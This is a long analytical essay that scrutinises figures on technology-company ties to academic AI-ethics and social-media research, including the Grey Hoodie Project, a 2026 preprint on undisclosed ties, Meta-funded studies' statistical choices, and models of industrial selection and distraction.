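The older figures come from *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021). Mohamed Abdalla was then a doctoral student in machine learning at the University of Toronto, and his brother Moustafa was a graduate student at Harvard Medical School. They listed the computer science faculty of MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto and removed emeritus professors and anyone without a tenure-track research post, which left 267 people. Then they searched for links between these people and 14 companies, including Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. They had chosen the companies through discussions and a vote among outsiders, and the list did not include firms such as Oracle, Netflix and Sony.

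The brothers counted professors' ties to the companies in two ways. *Direct funding* meant that a professor had at some time won a grant or award from one of the companies. *Any tie* also included company money received during a doctorate or postdoctoral post, and any job with a company, including internships and consulting. The AI ethics group consisted of professors who had published at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI between January 2015 and April 2020.

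| Group and measure | Yes | No | Unknown | Share of known cases | Share of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science, direct funding | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29% |
| All computer science, any tie | 125 | 23 | 119 | 84% | 47% |
| AI, direct funding | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36% |
| AI, any tie | 75 | 10 | 50 | 88% | 56% |
| AI ethics, direct funding | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39% |
| AI ethics, any tie | 32 | 1 | 16 | 97% | 65% |

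The well-known 58% is 19 of the 33 computer scientists at four elite universities who had written at least one paper on AI ethics and whose funding history was public. These 19 had at some time won money from one of 14 companies. Another 16 professors in the AI ethics group had websites that didn't give enough information about their funding. If none of those 16 had direct funding, the true share was 39%, and if all of them did, it was 71%. Professors who post a full CV may well differ from those who don't, so there is no good reason to assume that the unknown cases resemble the known ones. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), the first draft, called this lack of information the biggest stumbling block to the analysis.

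The group also leaves out philosophers, lawyers and sociologists from other departments, though they do much of the work in data ethics, and it includes anyone who wrote one fairness paper among fifty on robotics. The count doesn't include amounts, so a small prize in 2009 is treated the same as a grant that pays for a whole laboratory today. Abdalla and Abdalla write that a majority of AI ethics faculty "are looking to Big Tech for money", but the count shows only that they have received its money at some point.

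They also point out that the share with direct funding rises from 52% to 58% when they limit the count to people who write about ethics. But the share was also 58% among AI professors in general, compared with 44% (29 of 66) among computer scientists who didn't work on AI. The obvious explanation is that companies were funding AI research and that most computer scientists who write about AI ethics are AI researchers, so the figures are no evidence that companies sought out ethicists. Still, many of the people who assess the technology had taken money from the same companies as the people who build it, which is worrying if the money has any effect.

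The "any tie" figures depend heavily on how a tie is defined. Among the 33 ethics professors with a known history, the number with a tie rose from 19 to 32 when the Abdalla brothers also counted student funding and jobs. They argue that people who spend time in a pleasant company setting tend to absorb its view of what ethics is, not that a fellowship consciously biases a professor ten years later. That may be right on average, but exposure can also have the opposite effect. According to Williams (2021), in *The paper has been very divisive*, Mohamed Abdalla, who has a tie by his own wider definition, began to lose faith in Google while he was an intern there in the summer of 2017.

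The published tables contain a small error. In the breakdown of AI professors by university, the rows for Stanford and Berkeley repeat the numbers for ethics professors, so the breakdown doesn't add up to the total. The total agrees with the paper's other counts, and the percentages still hold.

### How the 84% travelled

The 84% figure has been cited for longer than the rest of the table. The 2022 blog post *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?*, from the technology policy centre Princeton CITP, restated it as the share of computer science professors who "receive at least some industry funding."

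The original paper supports almost none of that sentence. The sentence applies to all computer science professors a finding about 148 professors with known histories at four universities. It also presents money or a job from any of 14 named companies, at any time since graduate school, as current funding from industry. Anyone who wants a figure for funding can use the 52%, with the caveat that it covers past grants at four rich departments where nearly half the professors' histories were unknown. Abdalla and Abdalla warn against generalizing from these universities, because money and computing power are concentrated at elite institutions.

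Another of their numbers changed in a similar way when it was cited. They searched *Nature* and *Science* for commentaries on machine learning and topics such as fairness, bias or ethics. The search returned 68 pieces. Removing those by journalists left 51, of which 17 were about both AI and its effects on society. Ten of the 17, or 59%, had at least one author with a past or present financial link to one of the companies. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) reports this as 59% of papers on ethical and societal questions in "top AI journals". *Nature* and *Science* are not AI journals, and a reader is unlikely to guess that the percentage represents ten of 17 commentaries.

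The Princeton post also reports that five of the ten organizations that sponsored the most leading computer science conferences between 2019 and 2021 were Facebook, Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and a sixth was Google's DeepMind. Thomas Dietterich, an AI researcher, replied in the comments that none of this was evidence of control. Registration fees covered the core costs of the conferences Dietterich had helped to run, and sponsors' money paid for extras, such as student travel, that the conferences could go ahead without. Dietterich also suggested that companies have hired so many professors that academics may be setting the agenda inside the companies.

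The point about fees also applies to faculty grants. A count of who has received money doesn't show who depends on it. Measuring dependence would require knowing what share of a laboratory's budget comes from companies, and neither the post nor *The Grey Hoodie Project* includes that figure.

Williams reports that one conference rejected the paper as "conspiratorial" before another accepted it. Abdalla thought that many academics shared the concern but that "whoever acts first is most likely to get harmed", because the first to refuse the money would lose it while everyone else kept taking it.

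### Half of the papers, a fifth of the authors

The more recent measurement is better in several respects. In January 2026, Joseph Bak-Coleman, Jevin West and Carl Bergstrom of the University of Washington and Cailin O'Connor of the University of California, Irvine, released a preprint on social media research in major interdisciplinary journals. They examined 295 papers by 1,210 authors for ties to four companies, and checked every tie by hand. They counted only disclosable ties, meaning funding, employment or collaboration recent enough that the journal's rules required the author to declare it, so a fellowship from long ago would not count.

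The researchers found disclosable ties for 49% of the papers, about 145 of them, but only 20% of all the papers gave readers any sign of a tie. The remaining 29% are the basis for the headline of UC Irvine's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026). That headline is too broad, since the study covered a few prominent journals and the team didn't know whether specialist journals would look the same. Among papers whose authors formally declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie, so the usual declaration is not much help in telling independent work from the rest.

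The authors may not have been hiding anything. Collaboration counts as a tie, and that includes writing a paper with someone who works at a company. Suppose a psychologist publishes a study with a former student who has since joined Google, and no money changes hands. Many academics would see "competing interests" on a journal's form, think of money, and tick "none". If the psychologist does this and the journal's rules cover such collaborations, the psychologist has broken them, probably without noticing. Readers who care mainly about payments will learn more from a breakdown by type of tie than from the combined figure.

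The definition also misses some ties, because the team relied on public records, which seldom reveal consulting, shares, board seats or unrestricted gifts. A psychologist who owned a lot of Meta stock would count as independent, while the one with the former student would not. The team calls its estimate a conservative lower bound on industry influence, but it is a lower bound only on ties, and some ties, such as an unpaid joint paper, may bring very little influence.

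The figures for people are much lower than the figures for papers, because only 21% of the authors had ties. Both numbers come from the same data. A paper counts as tied if a single author has a tie, so large teams push the share up. If four people write a paper together and each has an independent 21% chance of a tie, the chance that at least one of them has a tie is:

1 − 0.79⁴ ≈ 61%

Half the research had ties to industry, but about one author in five had a tie of any kind.

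Those ties were also unevenly spread. The team measured them in company-years, so a person with ties to two companies for three years each has six. The most connected tenth of the authors held 79% of the total. Some concentration was inevitable, since four-fifths of the authors had no ties. But if the 254 or so tied authors had held equal shares, the top tenth of all authors would have had nearly half, well below 79%. The higher figure fits the team's description of a select group with long relationships to the companies.

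This pattern affects how worrying the ties are. Limited contact with industry across a whole field would be hard to avoid and perhaps harmless. A small group that keeps its ties for years, publishes in the most prominent journals and also judges other people's work could do more to set the field's direction. However, the study can't show whether companies approach scientists who are already prominent or whether company data and money help scientists become prominent.

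### The missing reviewers

Journals' academic editors and reviewers can have industry ties too. The team found ties for 34% of the editors. When it counted everyone known to be involved, 194 of the 295 papers (66%) had at least one tie.

Most reviewers are anonymous, so the team had to estimate how many had ties. It concluded that 79.9% of the papers probably had a tied author, editor or reviewer, and described this as saturation. A simplified calculation gives a similar figure. If each paper had two reviewers, each with a 29.9% chance of a tie, the chance that neither had one would be 0.701 × 0.701, or about 49%. About 50 of the 101 papers with no known tie would then still have none, and the other 245 papers would make up 83% of the total.

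That is three points above the published estimate. The lower number would follow if the reviewers of those 101 papers had ties at a rate of about 23% instead of 29.9%. It would also follow if the average paper among them had about one and a half reviewers still to estimate, because the others were already known. The first is quite likely in any case, since a paper on a subject that companies don't fund will probably go to reviewers who work on the same subject. The difference isn't important by itself, but it is a reminder that the result depends on people nobody has identified. Other assumptions move it further:

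| Assumption about the 101 remaining papers | Papers with a tie somewhere |
|---|---|
| No anonymous reviewer had a tie | 66% |
| Two reviewers, each at half the rate (about 15%) | 75% |
| Two reviewers who either both had ties or both had none, at 29.9% | 76% |
| Two independent reviewers at 29.9% | 83% |
| Three independent reviewers at 29.9% | 88% |

Editors often choose reviewers from the same circle of specialists, which makes the third row less surprising. If industry ties cluster within such circles, adding a second reviewer makes less difference than it would if the two reviewers' ties were unrelated.

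The most doubtful assumption is that anonymous reviewers have industry ties at the same rate as people whose names are known. Reviewers who let a journal publish their names may be more senior and so have had longer to form ties, which would make the estimate too high. Or reviewers with awkward ties may prefer to stay anonymous, which would make it too low. The journals know who the reviewers were and could settle this by matching their records against the public data, without releasing any names.

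Even a perfect estimate would need careful reading. By this standard, a harsh study of Facebook by four scholars with no industry ties would not count as independent if one reviewer had recently written a paper with a Google engineer, even if that reviewer only pointed out a missing reference. The figure gets closer to 100% as a journal involves more people, so a journal that added a third reviewer to make its checks stricter would look more compromised. The 49% figure for authors is more useful because authors choose the question and write the conclusions, and because it doesn't depend on guesses about reviewers.

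### What researchers said back

In October 2026, O'Connor wrote in *It's now official, tech is the new tobacco* that complaints about the team's work often come from academics who take money from technology companies or work with them. These academics asked the team to tone the work down, called it polemical, and said that their friends at Meta were good people and good researchers. They also objected to the comparison with tobacco, which O'Connor and other collaborators had drawn in an earlier paper.

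None of these complaints changes the 49% figure. An excellent researcher can still have a tie that a journal wants to know about, and whether social media resembles cigarettes has no bearing on the count. To lower the figure, a critic would have to argue that joint papers shouldn't count or find errors in the recorded ties. Checking for errors is difficult because the team has not released its data, saying it couldn't adequately conceal the identities of the people in it. That is a reasonable explanation, and the team describes its statistical models in detail instead. But outsiders still have to take the individual judgements on trust, much as they do when a company withholds data to protect its users. This summary of the critics also comes from the person they were criticizing, who is unlikely to have chosen their strongest arguments.

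The team followed its own advice and disclosed its ties to the industry. West had been senior personnel on a $50,000 Meta grant in 2018 but received no funding for the work. West and Bergstrom gave a paid talk at Amazon, and each had attended a conference where a technology company paid for the accommodation. Their research centre has received money and computing credits from Microsoft. On some definitions, these ties would put the team among the people it was counting, though they do not seem to have softened its criticism.

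Researchers with no such ties can also come under suspicion. Candice Odgers, who has worked on child and adolescent mental health for 25 years, disputes the claim that social media is causing an epidemic of mental illness among the young. In *No. I was not paid to critique the Anxious Generation* (Odgers, 2026), she says that people accuse her of taking Meta's money whenever she makes such an argument, and that Meta does not fund her research. She was replying to a newspaper article, not to the preprint, but her post shows how easily a statistic about a field could become an accusation against a person. Even if half the papers in some journals have ties to the industry, a scientist's conclusions are a poor guide to whether she has such ties herself.

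### Counts for AI

Nobody appears to have published a similar study of AI ethics in 2025 or 2026, one that checks each researcher's funding, jobs and collaborations. Recent counts of AI papers in general use cruder measures.

Gnewuch and Ruas used the acknowledgements in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences to identify who funded the work. From 2018 to 2022, 10% of the papers acknowledged funding from a company. The annual share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Public and non-profit funders supported 51% of the papers. Although the paper's title refers to Big Tech, the company count includes any funder that was neither public nor non-profit.

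*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) looked at authors' employers. Of 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, 27.65% had at least one author from a company. In 2024, the share was more than a third. Fewer than 3% of all the papers were written entirely by company staff, so most papers with a company author also had authors from outside industry.

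Both studies cover two language-processing conferences, ACL and EMNLP. Gnewuch and Ruas found company funding behind 11% of the papers there in 2018–2022. Over a longer period, Bosten and Kleinberg found company authors on 32% of the papers at ACL and 35% at EMNLP. The different years explain part of the gap, but most of it probably comes from what each study counted. Counting funding misses papers that Google engineers write during working hours, because they have no grant to acknowledge, while counting company authors misses professors with Google grants, because they list a university address.

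A third count, by Birhane and colleagues, included either kind of tie but covered only heavily cited machine-learning papers. According to Princeton CITP, nearly 80% of those from 2018–19 had a corporate link. Estimates for the same field within a few years of each other can therefore be 10% or 80% without either being wrong.

Bosten and Kleinberg call every paper with a company author a conflict of interest, though they stress that a conflict need not be a problem. Their label is defensible, but these ties are the most visible kind, because the employer's name is printed under the title. Counting author affiliations can't reveal undisclosed ties like those in the social media study.

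The closest thing to a recent figure for AI ethics has the same limitation. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of how people in companies try to build AI responsibly. About 20% had an author from industry, and 87% had one from a university. The 20% doesn't include university authors who have company grants or who depend on a company for access. Dependence on access is probably common in this kind of research, since a professor who wants to interview a company's engineers may need the company's permission. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had written papers of the kind they were reviewing.

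*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticizes an article that called for AI policy to be based on scientific evidence, and reports that five of the article's 17 authors had undisclosed positions at for-profit companies. One was a vice president at Meta, and the others had co-founded firms such as Databricks, Together.ai and World Labs. Abdalla and Abdalla's list of 14 companies includes Meta, under its old name of Facebook, but none of the other firms, so a search using that list would have found only one of the five. The list also omits Anthropic.

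## Does industry money change what research finds?

A tie shows that a company could have influenced a researcher, but the researcher might have reached the same conclusions without the money. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* describes how companies can affect what the public learns. Without committing fraud, a company can keep its own studies private, publish only the flattering ones, design a study so that harm is hard to detect, fund academics whose methods already suit it, or pay for good research on other causes of the harm. Leaks show directly that technology companies have kept findings private. Evidence for the other practices comes from individual studies, computer models and the history of other industries.

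### Studies that stay inside

A drug company usually has to run a trial to learn about a side effect, but a social media company comes across many harms in its ordinary work, because its staff moderate posts and its software records what people do. Its researchers need permission to publish, so the findings can easily stay inside the company.

Most of the public evidence concerns Meta. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal research, including work on Instagram and teenagers' mental health. Four staff members later gave the US Congress documents showing that colleagues had worried since 2017 about children lying about their ages to use virtual-reality products meant for older people. The team concludes from such cases that technology companies "routinely detect harm and choose not to disclose their findings."

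The leaks are good evidence for everything in that sentence except "routinely", because nobody outside Meta knows how many studies it ran or how many found nothing wrong. The team also cites Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru, but Gebru's paper surveyed known problems, so Google wasn't hiding a discovery.

Internal research can also be weaker than it looks in a headline. A survey that asks teenagers whether an app makes them feel worse records their opinion about the cause, which may be wrong. But some companies' private research has been very good. In the late 1970s Exxon's scientists predicted global temperatures very accurately, and asbestos companies were among the first to notice lung damage because their own employees were falling ill. In both cases the public waited decades for independent researchers to catch up.

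### Publishing the good news

A funder can also control publication by contract. Social Science Space's *The Perils of Industry Funded Research* (2019) describes an early-career academic who learned that a funding contract signed by her supervisor restricted what she could publish. A company doesn't need such a clause for its own staff, because it can choose which of their papers to approve.

Meta's researchers have published work suggesting that Facebook helps people cope with grief, live longer, repay favours and vote. All of this may be true. The difficulty is that readers can't tell what else the company studied. Suppose it tries 20 ways of reducing hate speech, none of which works, and each has a 5% chance of appearing to work by luck. The chance that at least one appears to work is:

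1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

If the company publishes only that one, every number in the paper can be accurate and the conclusion will still be wrong.

The team suspects that something like this happened with a 2023 paper in which Facebook employees reported less hate speech after the company banned several important accounts. Hate speech had surged on all platforms during the protests of 2020 and then subsided, so almost anything Facebook did at the peak would have seemed to help. The team knows of no paper in which Facebook reported an intervention that failed. That is suspicious, but journals prefer successes, and university researchers also leave many failed experiments unpublished. A complete list of the interventions Facebook tried would settle the question.

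Facebook also published some unfavorable findings. In a 2010 study with two authors from the company, people who spent more time reading other users' content felt lonelier. The same study is part of the most specific accusation against Meta's research.

### Did Meta judge harms more strictly than benefits?

The accusation is *design bias*, meaning choices of sample, period, outcome or threshold that make one result more likely than another. It concerns the threshold for the p-value, the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05. According to the team, Meta's research accepted p below 0.1 as evidence of benefits to well-being and p below 0.05 as evidence of higher voter turnout. But when a study of the 2020 US election found a possible effect on votes with p = 0.015, the researchers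 adjusted the figure to 0.076 because they had run many tests, and judged the effect not significant.

The original work doesn't support the first part of this. Burke, Marlow and Lento, in *Social network activity and social well-being*, surveyed 1,193 adult Facebook users and matched their answers to two months of activity on the site. They separated direct communication, such as messages and comments, from passively reading what others posted. The slides from their presentation give these associations:

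| Activity | Access to new people and ideas | Support from close friends | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct communication | +0.08 (p < 0.1) | +0.11 (p < 0.05) | −0.11 (p < 0.05) |
| Passive reading | −0.10 (p < 0.05) | −0.09 (p < 0.1) | +0.15 (p < 0.001) |

Two results fall between 0.05 and 0.1. One would be good for Facebook and the other bad, and the slides describe both as "no relationship". Counting the first as a benefit would require counting the second as a harm. The strongest result in the table is about loneliness, and a company would be unlikely to choose that finding.

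The vote effect comes from Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*. They paid about a quarter of 19,857 Facebook users to leave the site for six weeks before the election, and the rest to leave for one week. They did the same with 15,585 Instagram users. They measured eight main outcomes for each platform, which makes 16 tests. If neither platform had any effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 56% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05, so some correction was necessary.

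They controlled the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false alarms among the results a study declares significant. In its standard form, the adjusted value, called q, is roughly:

q = p × number of tests ÷ the result's rank, counting from the smallest p

The vote effect ranked third, behind the two platforms' effects on political participation, so the standard formula gives 0.015 × 16 ÷ 3 = 0.08. The researchers used a slightly more powerful version and got 0.076. The vote effect still fails without the Instagram tests, which could be seen as padding the count. It ranks second among Facebook's eight outcomes, so the standard formula gives 0.015 × 8 ÷ 2 = 0.06.

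With six outcomes instead of eight, q would have been 0.045 and the result would have passed. But the researchers had registered their plan, including the rule that q must be below 0.05 for every test, before they collected the final survey, so they couldn't have picked the rule to get rid of this result.

The rule did have uneven effects, as these results for people who left Facebook show:

| Effect of leaving Facebook | p | q | Awkward for Facebook? |
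|---|---|---|---|
| Less political participation, mostly online | < 0.01 | < 0.01 | No |
| Less knowledge of recent news | < 0.01 | < 0.01 | No |
| Better at telling true claims from false ones | 0.012 | 0.132 | Yes |
| Fewer net votes for Trump | 0.015 | 0.076 | Yes |
| Less hostility towards the other party | 0.049 | 0.189 | Yes |
| Lower overall political knowledge | 0.069 | 0.190 | No |

Three results in the table were significant at the usual 0.05 level before correction but not after, and all three were awkward for Facebook. The correction may have hidden real harms, or the harms may have been too small for the study to establish. These results are best treated as open questions, and the researchers made this fairly easy by printing the uncorrected figures and listing the possible effect on votes in the abstract as one of four key findings. Matthew Gentzkow, a lead author, called that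 effect "not tiny" in a seminar reported by Nieman Lab. An effect of that size would be about the same as 1.3% of Trump's voters switching to Biden.

The accusation holds up better for turnout. In *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) reported that election-day messages on Facebook had led more people to vote in 2010. In *Social influence and political mobilization*, Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment for the 2012 presidential election. Turnout was 74.08% among people assigned to receive the messages and 73.91% among those who weren't, a difference that could easily have been chance. Adjusting for whether each person had voted in 2010 raised the estimated effect to 0.24 percentage points (p = 0.0266). This adjustment is a sensible way to make an estimate more precise, but the article reports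 several other tests and mentions no correction for them. The strictest common correction multiplies p by the number of tests, so with even two tests the result would no longer be significant at the usual 0.05 level.

The number of tests justified the correction in the election study, and the turnout study should probably have had one too. This difference in strictness is weak evidence of a plan to protect Meta, because mostly different people ran the two studies, eight years apart, and social scientists became much more careful about multiple tests over that time.

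### Short breaks and late counts

Other design choices may matter more than the threshold. Researchers can't easily find people who have never used social media, so they usually pay users to take a break. If years of use make someone depressed or hostile, a few weeks away may not undo the harm. The participant's friends are also still online, and the team compares the participant to a non-smoker in an office full of smokers.

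A null result doesn't prove that a platform is safe. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut content from like-minded sources in 23,377 users' feeds by about a third during the 2020 election and found no measurable effect on eight political attitudes. The experiment showed that this change didn't reduce polarization over that period, but it didn't rule out that years of such content had increased it. Experiments with breaks from Facebook can reveal some harms, though. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* describes one conducted during the 2022 French presidential election. Combined with earlier experiments, it suggests that leaving Facebook improves well-being by 0.05 standard deviations, which is small but distinguishable from zero.

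The choice of what to count can make a remedy look better than it is. Twitter tested whether user-written notes adding context to misleading posts reduced engagement with them. The researchers measured the reduction only after a note had appeared. Suppose that, without a note, people would share a false post 1,000 times, 800 of them before a note could arrive. If the note halves the remaining shares, the researchers can truthfully report a 50% reduction, even though total sharing fell by only 10%. Both figures are useful, but someone deciding whether notes can control misinformation needs the second.

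### How funding can bias a field without corrupting anyone

In *industrial selection*, a company funds researchers whose existing methods or topics suit it, without interfering in how they do their research. Holman and Bruner's *Experimentation by industrial selection* gives an example from heart medicine. Some researchers believed that suppressing irregular heartbeats would prevent heart attacks, while others doubted it. Drug companies funded the believers, who were honest but mistaken. By the time other researchers established that the drugs were dangerous, thousands of patients had died.

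Holman and Bruner then built a computer model of the process. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, explain how it works:

1. Twenty scientists choose between two treatments. The better one succeeds 50% of the time and the worse one 45%, but the scientists don't know this.
2. Each scientist tries the treatment that seems better, then updates her beliefs from her own results and those of the colleagues she hears from.
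3. Methods differ, so one scientist's experiments make a treatment look a little better than it is, and another's make it look a little worse.
4. A company funds the scientists whose methods favour its product by more than a set amount, and they run more experiments.
5. Over time some scientists leave and others join.

The company's money draws researchers away from the better treatment, and the effect grows as their methods become more varied. Varied methods usually protect science, because one group's mistake shows up in another group's results. Here they also give the company more methods to choose from.

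In an invented example, ten laboratories study whether an app harms teenagers. Five use a method that finds harm 80% of the time, and five use one that finds it 30% of the time. Each laboratory publishes two papers.

| | Papers from the 80% method | Papers from the 30% method | Share reporting harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the company's money | 10, of which 8 report harm | 10, of which 3 report harm | 11 of 20, or 55% |
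| After it triples the second group's output | 10, of which 8 report harm | 30, of which 9 report harm | 17 of 40, or 42.5% |

Papers reporting harm have gone from a majority to a minority, though no laboratory has changed its method or hidden a result. Public money may not reverse this. If a government agency pays for 20 more papers and allocates them in proportion to past output, 15 go to the second group, and the share reporting harm stays at 42.5%. If it divides them equally between the groups, the share rises to 46.7%. In Holman and Bruner's model, awarding public grants on merit makes the problem worse, because the researchers the company favours look more productive and win those grants as well.

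The example doesn't show which method is right. If the app is harmless, the 80% method produces many false alarms, and the company has made the average more accurate. Holman and Bruner can call the result a bias because they decided in advance which treatment was better, but nobody knows that in a real dispute. The example does suggest that readers could group the papers by method. They would then see both the 80% and the 30%, and could discuss which method deserves more trust.

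Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto thought the original model gave the company too much knowledge, since it could see in advance how each scientist's experiments would tend to turn out. In their own version, with 100 scientists and 400 rounds of funding, the company has to learn this from published results. The company still often prevented the scientists from agreeing on the truth, and when their methods varied widely, it could move them to the opposite conclusion. But in those runs the company was the only funder, and it could pay for as many scientists as it liked. When another funder handed out money at random, the scientists usually reached the right answer, though more slowly. Technology research has other funders too. In Gnewuch and Ruas's count of AI conference papers, public and non-profit bodies supported about five times as many as companies did.

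To find out whether industrial selection has happened in technology research, someone has to look at whom companies fund, because these models can't show that it has. The Brains Blog's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* treats Holman and Bruner's model as a counterexample to the belief that industry money biases science by corrupting researchers. If that belief is wrong, declarations of honesty and ethics training won't be enough.

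### Good research as a distraction

A company can also support sound research on other causes of a harm linked to its product, which draws attention away from the product. This is called *industrial distraction*. Coca-Cola funded research on lack of exercise as a cause of obesity, and exercise does affect weight. Tobacco companies promoted research on asbestos, which does cause lung cancer.

True findings can still shift a reasonable person's view in the company's favour. Suppose teenagers' anxiety has risen, and the two possible causes are an app's design and lost sleep. Before the rise, you gave each an independent 50% chance of being at work and thought either would be enough to cause it. Given the rise, the chance that the app is at work is two in three. Then a good study shows that lost sleep is definitely at work. Since that already explains the rise, the chance that the app is also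 at work drops back to one in two. Your reasoning is correct, but the app could still be harmful, and you may now feel less need for anyone to study it.

In technology, the alternative cause is often users' own behavior. The team points to a 2015 study in which Facebook researchers argued that users' choices contributed more to polarization than the algorithm did. Google, Facebook and Twitter also funded or assisted research on "nudges", such as labels that discourage people from sharing false stories.

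The loneliness study has a similar history. Facebook (2016) told the public that the internet's effect on well-being "depends on how you use it", because talking with friends goes with feeling better and just reading about other people doesn't. That is a fair summary and useful advice. But Facebook designs the feed, so it has a lot of influence over how much time people spend reading instead of talking. The same finding could have led to advice that Facebook change its product.

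None of these examples shows that a company intended to distract anyone. Companies have practical reasons to fund research on labels, which they can add without rebuilding the service. Academics might also have studied users even without encouragement, because companies released more data on them, so the effect of data access is hard to separate from the effect of any attempt to distract.

### Fewer ties where the platform is the subject

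If companies steer researchers away from studying their products, industry ties should be more common in some topics than in others. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) checked this with the 295 papers they had searched for ties. They sorted the papers into five groups of 31 to 82 by how much their reference lists overlapped.

Papers with industry ties were unusually common in the group on misinformation sharing, where much of the work consists of experiments on why people share false headlines. They were unusually rare in the group on platform dynamics, which deals more with how things spread through networks. The misinformation group had nearly twice as many papers, but they received about half as many citations each on average. Industrial distraction would produce this pattern, since research on misinformation sharing is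 mainly about users, while research on platform dynamics is more likely to implicate the platform.

In the other three groups, on mental health, political behaviour and social network analysis, papers with ties were about as common as in the whole collection. This counts against a simple story of distraction, because mental health is probably the subject on which social media companies have most to lose, and they seem to have neither favoured nor avoided it.

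Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't establish cause. Company money may have changed what researchers study, or companies may have picked people who already studied sharing, which would be industrial selection. There are also more ordinary explanations. A specialist in networks can do a lot with mathematics and public data, and may never need to deal with a company. And if a busy laboratory that studies headlines wins a company grant, all its papers over the next few years count as tied, and they can soon make up much of a small group.

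The pattern among authors is just as ambiguous. Researchers with six or more of these papers almost always had ties, but company support may have followed their prominence instead of causing it. A better test would compare researchers who narrowly won a company's grant with those who narrowly missed one. If the two groups were similar beforehand and the winners then shifted towards studying users, the money would be the likely reason. Companies have the applicant lists this study would need.

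The analysis also covers only the papers' topics. It doesn't show whether papers with industry ties are more favorable to the companies than independent papers on the same question, which is what most people want to know.

### What drug trials add

Medical researchers have answered this question for drugs. They have far more evidence to work with, since industry was paying for about two-thirds of medical research worldwide by 2011, and many trials test whether a drug works better than an alternative, so their results can be compared. In 2017 Lundh and colleagues reviewed the evidence for Cochrane, an organization that combines the results of medical studies. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto report that this review and earlier ones found industry-sponsored studies significantly more likely to favour the sponsor.

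The same reviews found that sponsored trials were as good as others on standard measures of quality, and sometimes better, for instance at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which drug. Fraud and sloppiness are therefore poor explanations for the difference. More likely explanations include comparing a new drug with the wrong dose of an old one, choosing an outcome that is easy to improve but matters little to patients, and not publishing disappointing trials. Part of the difference may also be innocent, because a company has good reason to pay for trials of drugs it expects to work.

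This makes it hard to believe that technology research is immune. It also undermines the common defence that funding doesn't matter if a study is rigorous. But we can't infer the size of the effect in technology from its size in medicine, because the companies want different results. A drug company usually wants to show that its product has a benefit, so it needs a trial sensitive enough to detect one. A social media company accused of causing depression would rather find that its product has no effect. A small sample, a short study period or a vague questionnaire can help produce that finding, even if nobody intends it.

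### Is technology the new tobacco?

Critics' favourite comparison is with the tobacco industry, and its methods do have a lot in common with those of technology companies. *When Is It Okay to Ban Research (Funding)* describes how tobacco companies funded distracting research at universities, medical centres and even cancer institutes, partly to build relationships with experts who might testify in court that the science was uncertain. Scientists with tobacco money were also less likely to find a link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. Cigarette companies promoted filters that were supposed to make smoking safer but did little. The paper compares these to labels and nudges that social media companies publicise but that don't address misinformation at scale.

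People who reject the comparison with tobacco can point to the difference in harm. Cigarettes killed an estimated 100 million people in the twentieth century. Scientists still disagree about how much social media harms teenagers, and some of the doubters, such as Candice Odgers, take no money from Meta. The tobacco industry's research funding looks sinister in large part because the reassuring research was wrong. If the reassuring research on social media turns out to be right, the same kind of funding will look much more innocent. The products also differ in what they offer. People use social media to find work, talk to their families and organize politically, so even a harmful service may be worth improving instead of giving up.

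The evidence about intent is also incomplete. Tobacco companies knew about the danger and set out to make the science look unsettled. The leaked Meta research that the team cites shows that staff knew about possible harms, but the team's evidence for a deliberate campaign of doubt is mostly that the methods resemble those of tobacco companies. A company can fund convenient research because it believes its product is safe. Intent matters when assigning blame, but less when deciding how much to trust the research, since industrial selection has the same effect when the company is sincere.

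The comparison with tobacco companies understates how much researchers depend on technology companies for data. Scientists could study whether smoking caused cancer by finding smokers and examining their medical records, without asking a cigarette company. A researcher who wants to know what an algorithm showed a depressed teenager last year usually needs data that only the company has.

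## Can a partnership with a company produce independent findings?

Researchers who need a company's data can work with the company on terms meant to stop it from deciding what they find. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, has entered three such partnerships. They differ in who chose the researchers, who paid and who held the data, so comparing them helps show which terms matter.

### Social Science One

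In 2018, the year of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford founded Social Science One as a go-between for Facebook and academics. Facebook would supply data, the organization would decide which academics could use it, and Facebook would have no right to approve findings before publication. The company therefore could not reward friendly researchers with data or block a hostile article.

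Facebook kept these promises, but slowly. King and Persily wrote in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research* (February 2020) that a release they had expected to take two months had taken twenty. The main obstacle was privacy. Facebook sometimes argued that European law and its settlement with the Federal Trade Commission prevented researchers from analysing data on individuals, even without their names. King and Persily thought this too cautious, but acknowledged that Facebook, not they, had had to pay a $5 billion fine. Facebook (2020) said it had spent more than $11 million and assigned over 20 full-time staff to the work, which suggests it wasn't deliberately stalling.

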